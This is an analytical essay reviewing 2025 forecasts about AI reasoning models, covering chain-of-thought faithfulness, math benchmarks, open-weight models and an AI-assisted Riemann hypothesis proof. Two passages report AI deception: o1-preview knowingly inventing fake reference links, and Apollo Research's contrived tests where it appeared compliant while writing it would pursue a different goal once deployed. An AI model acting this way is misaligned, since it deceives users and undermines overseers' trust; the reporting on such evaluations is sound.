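Heaven put "reasoning" in quotation marks. Whether the word applies to these models was still in dispute in July 2026, when John Pavlus surveyed the debate in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. Pavlus thought such quotation marks might seem churlish by then, since an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics that May. But he found good evidence that a model's written steps may have little to do with how it reaches its answer.

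Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text and found that the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University got some of the benefit of a chain of thought from strings of dots. Another team found that 30% to 60% of the steps in openly available reasoning models' chains of thought had minimal effect on their answers to math questions.

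These experiments are a strong argument against treating a chain of thought as a transcript, but a weaker one against saying that the models reason. Even a dot gives the model another round of calculation, so some of the useful calculation may not appear in the text. The UK AI Security Institute's finding that newer models can solve hard problems without written working also supports this.

The chain of thought can also reveal signs of deception. In the system card, OpenAI described using GPT-4o to check about 102,000 of o1-preview's responses for deception. GPT-4o flagged 0.8% of them, and in about half of those the chain of thought suggested that the model had known its answer was wrong. In one case, a user asked for more references about brownies. In its chain of thought, the model wrote that it could not look up web addresses and should produce plausible ones. Its answer then listed links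 to pages that did not exist.

Kambhampati explains the models' success differently. He thinks they perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching, and that the intermediate text works like mumbling to jog one's memory. This would help explain why the models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where training can reward answers that a computer has checked. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects such criticism. He told Pavlus that a well-known negative study by Apple researchers had picked up a training quirk absent from models since GPT-5.5. He also said that OpenAI's model had solved the May problem by reasoning as a person would, without proof-checking software.

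Bubeck invited sceptics to read the chain of thought, but Pavlus pointed out that OpenAI had published only a rewritten summary, which two experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model. Outsiders therefore have to study smaller, open models and hope that the results carry over. Astra's success with unfamiliar games is difficult to explain as retrieval alone, unless retrieval is defined so broadly that it includes most of what people mean by reasoning. The lapses on Google's easy questions suggest that even the best models do not apply simple procedures reliably. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Pavlus that people should want reliability from an AI system, whether or not they call what it does reasoning.

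### The safety tests

Neither O'Donnell's newsletter nor Heaven's January entry mentioned the outside safety tests in o1's system card. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that in contrived scenarios o1-preview sometimes complied with its developers' goals while writing that it would pursue a different goal once deployed. But Apollo did not believe the model was capable of scheming that could cause a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous capabilities, found that o1-preview worked no better on its own than the best public model, but METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities in the time available.

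## What the reporting led readers to expect, and what happened

o1 mattered to forecasters because it gave AI companies a second way to improve their models just as the first one seemed to be slowing down. Until 2024, most progress had come from larger pretraining runs. Each equal gain took a multiple of the previous computing power, and by November 2024 news reports said that the newest runs were bringing smaller gains than developers had hoped for. Anyone who simply extended the pretraining trend would have expected a slowdown.

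Reinforcement learning also requires multiplying the computing power for each equal gain, but companies had spent little on it. A developer that spends $1 million on this stage of training can raise its budget tenfold three times to reach $1 billion. Pretraining runs that already cost more than $100 million had much less room to grow. Reinforcement learning could therefore deliver several large improvements in quick succession, which a forecast based on pretraining alone would miss. It was harder to predict how far the improvements would extend beyond exam questions. Heaven's 2025 articles include several guesses, some his own and some from people he interviewed.

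### Heaven's own forecast

MIT Technology Review introduced its January 2025 list of trends by calling prediction "a fool's game". Heaven made few risky predictions in his entry on reasoning models. He wrote that many companies were building models like o1, that the technique would make them better at tasks "from cooking to coding", and that it was crucial for agents. In its introduction, the magazine treated the continued growth of agents as too obvious to include.

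The technique spread as quickly as Heaven expected. In June 2025, he reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were all scoring around 90% on the AIME, where o1 had scored 74% on a single try.

Agents also became much more common. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarised an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that nearly two billion agents could soon exist. That figure is an upper bound on how many agents the world could run, assuming they use cheap models, and doesn't measure how many do useful work. Tests in which AI systems work for hours without help are better evidence. Several are described below, and they mostly support Heaven, at least for coding and mathematics. The evidence is thinner for tasks closer to cooking, at the other end of his range. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s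 most famous problem*, thought it possible that models could solve the hardest mathematics problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Free models and the largest companies

Itamar Friedman, who runs the AI coding startup Qodo, gave Heaven a bolder forecast in the same month. He expected that published methods like DeepSeek's would lead to many capable free models and that the largest companies would lose some of their advantage.

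The free models did arrive. Most are "open-weight", meaning the developer publishes the trained model for anyone to download and run. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), a congressional report found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones on general tests.

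They are much weaker in research mathematics. First Proof (2026) tests AI on problems from mathematicians' own research. In October 2026, it gave five systems ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human input, and 30 experts graded the anonymised answers. ProofCouncil, a program that repeatedly uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems for $1,888. Astra alone solved seven for $36. The one open-weight entrant, which used Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 and made major errors in every answer it submitted.

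The reviewers judged the open-weight system generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025, which would put it at least half a year behind when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the summer. One entrant and ten problems are too few to measure the gap precisely. A company that downloads a model for free still has to pay for the computers that run it, and on these problems the open-weight system cost about 55 times as much to run as Astra and solved none.

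The largest companies did not lose much commercially, either. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Friedman was right about the supply of free models, but so far he has been mostly wrong about their effect on the leading companies. Published methods let other companies follow the leaders, but the leaders kept improving. DeepSeek's method also needs a strong base model and a lot of computing power, which the largest companies can most easily afford.

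### What mathematicians expected in June 2025

Heaven's article on mathematics contains the boldest forecasts in the group, most of them from his interviewees. Emily de Oliveira Santos had a topology problem that o1 solved and GPT-4 could not, but she did not conclude that such models would make good research partners. She told Heaven that Olympiad problems often depend on clever tricks, while research is more exploratory and has many more parts.

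Martin Bridson, a mathematician at Oxford, was impressed by AI's results at the Olympiad but not surprised. Training camps teach many teenagers to solve such problems, he said, so a machine ought to be able to learn too. Bridson is also president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Six were still open, and he told Heaven that "we're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about them.

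Sergei Gukov of the California Institute of Technology, who coaches Olympiad teams, explained the difference by describing a proof as a path of steps from a starting point to a conclusion. In school mathematics, the path might be 10 or 20 steps long, or 40 at most, and the same steps recur from one problem to the next. For the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six open problems, he guessed that the path might take a million lines of computer proof. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. With ten options at every step, there are 10^40 possible paths of 40 steps and 10^1,000,000 possible paths of a million steps.

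Heaven himself wrote that no AI system could sift through so many possibilities. He ended the article by predicting that "the true breakthroughs will still come from the minds of people", though AI tools might point out new directions and dead ends.

The article also gave some evidence for a less cautious forecast. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which has a language model write programs and then repeatedly improves the best ones, had just beaten the best human results on more than 50 unsolved mathematical puzzles. Heaven also described FrontierMath, a new Epoch AI test made up of original problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped write. Experts needed hours to solve each problem, if they could solve it at all. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 19%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13%.

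By September 2026, the top score on FrontierMath was 94%, according to Todd. 量子位 reported in a Chinese news article, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), that Astra had solved the last unsolved problem in Tier 4, the benchmark's research-level section. That means every Tier 4 problem has been solved at least once by some AI system, which is a weaker achievement than one model solving them all reliably. Even so, Epoch considered the section saturated, or too easy to separate the best models. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham introduced Epoch's harder version, which uses 68 problems from the collection of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that no one had solved as of August 2026.

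### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of that number is off by at most about 1.1 million. Similar limits apply however far one counts.

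On 20 November 2026, a little over 17 months after Heaven's article, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, not an easier one that resembled it. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

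Williams recounts that OpenAI's models had also resolved a well-known conjecture of Erdős's in May and another Millennium problem, about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September. In October, the company released 706 significant results at once. Geordie Williamson, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, had told Heaven in 2025 that mathematicians were "certainly not getting inundated with new theorems at this stage". This was true when he said it and remained true for about 16 months.

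Bridson's forecast was wrong on any ordinary reading of "very far away", though many others also expected slower progress. Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

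### Where the argument failed

Gukov was right that the path would be long. The proof has 17 times as many lines as he guessed, although a tidier version might be much shorter. Williams mentions a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, which mathematicians are still checking.

The mistake was to infer that a long path puts a proof out of reach. The number of possible paths is a serious obstacle for a program that tries them all, but much less of one for a program that can set intermediate goals. With ten options at each step, again, and a path of 40 steps, a program that has a correct stopping point after every fifth step needs to search only eight stretches of 100,000 possible paths each, or 800,000 paths in total instead of 10^40. Mathematicians call such stopping points lemmas, and Lean can check each one separately.

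Gukov had already begun to work along these lines. He and his colleagues had built a system that combined many moves into "supermoves". One model proposed new moves, and another checked whether they helped. They used the system to rule out a supposed counterexample to the Andrews-Curtis conjecture, a 60-year-old problem in algebra. Mathematicians had worked on that counterexample for four decades. Heaven described this work in the same article, so his statement that no AI system could sift through the possibilities was true only of a search without such shortcuts.

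Someone still has to find the right lemmas, and human insight may have remained important there. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge recalled starting with an easier version of the setting, then steering the work towards another in which he might be able to combine two ideas. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. By his account, the breakthrough came partly from a human mind, as Heaven had predicted, but "scout" poorly describes Claude's contribution.

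Bridson's point about training camps explained why machines did well at contests, but it showed that they would do badly at research only if they could learn nothing beyond what a camp can teach. There is some evidence that they can do more. Nature reported in 2026 that Liam Price, an amateur with no formal training in mathematics, had used ChatGPT to solve another of Erdős's problems, and that the model's strategy surprised specialists. The magazine contrasted this with other AI solutions, which suggests that many of the earlier ones had used familiar methods.

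Nobody yet knows whether the Riemann proof contains new mathematical ideas or is a huge arrangement of known tricks. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If the proof uses only known tricks, de Oliveira Santos, Bridson and Gukov were right about what AI does well but wrong about how much it could achieve that way. Williams thought the proof too long and rough to say whether it offered ideas that mathematicians could use elsewhere.

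### What may survive of the doubts

Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't yet know why.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that this failing disqualifies it as a proof, because they define a proof as something intelligible and shareable that gives people insight. This is mostly a dispute about the word "proof". Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books on what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and those results now hold whether or not anyone understands why it is true. De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing about what mathematicians value, since many mathematicians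 are unhappy to be given so many answers they cannot learn from.

Bridson's institute, the Clay Mathematics Institute, has taken a middle position. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and predicted that reaching a rigorous human understanding of the result would be arduous. The prize rules require a result to be correct and to have the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and the institute is in no hurry to complete its evaluation.

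Shorter AI proofs have a milder form of the same problem. In First Proof's October test, reviewers found that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. They also found the writing generally weak, even in the best system's answers.

Williamson's deepest doubt remains largely untested. He told Heaven that it is one thing for a computer to play Go at a superhuman level and another for it to invent Go. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggested that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37", after the move with which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo astonished expert players in 2016. The comparison is apt, but it also supports Williamson's point, because AlphaGo made that move in a game people had invented, just as Claude helped to answer a question Riemann had chosen.

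### "The very beginning"

Heaven interviewed OpenAI's Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki in July 2025, a month after the mathematics article appeared. Both were far more optimistic than the mathematicians. They said that reasoning models were at their "very beginning" and that scaling laws, the regular relationships between computing power and performance, still held. They thought the measure to watch was how long a model could work by itself.

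OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) later gave a related measure, an estimate of how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help, sorted by how long a person would need. For tasks of two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Results varied widely by type of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

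A doubling in seven months fits the claim that reasoning models were at an early stage. But an agent that fails more than half the time on an afternoon's work still needs someone to check it. The figures also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. The rise understates progress if researchers delegate harder work as the agents improve, and overstates it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents usually fail.

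How long a task takes a person is also different from how long an agent works alone. First Proof's systems had 24 hours, but the low cost of Astra's answers suggests that Astra used little of that time. The human time is more informative, since an agent can easily work all day without making progress.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chen and Pachocki had an obvious interest in predicting progress, but their forecast has so far held up better than those of the independent experts in Heaven's June article.

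### How much credit reasoning training deserves

Pretraining has also improved unusually fast, so the kind of training that OpenAI introduced with o1 may not explain all of this. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR analysed OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. The models' average error, or loss, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

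Pretraining, which seemed to be reaching its limits in late 2024, has therefore recovered strongly. A test on one company's code cannot show how much this contributed to results in mathematics, but it makes it hard to believe that reasoning training alone produced the gains. The two methods also depend on each other. Reinforcement learning needs a strong base model, and reasoning models may have helped to improve pretraining, because OpenAI's agents now do part of the company's research. To separate the contributions, a developer would have to apply the same reinforcement learning to old and new base models and compare the results.

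Todd's review of forecasts is another reason for caution. He scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that almost everyone had underestimated its progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, yet he had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026.

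These forecasters had already seen o1 and its early successors, so they knew companies had a second way to improve their models. Many still expected much slower progress than occurred. People who studied AI for a living made similar but smaller mistakes than Bridson did, so his looks less like a mathematician's prejudice.
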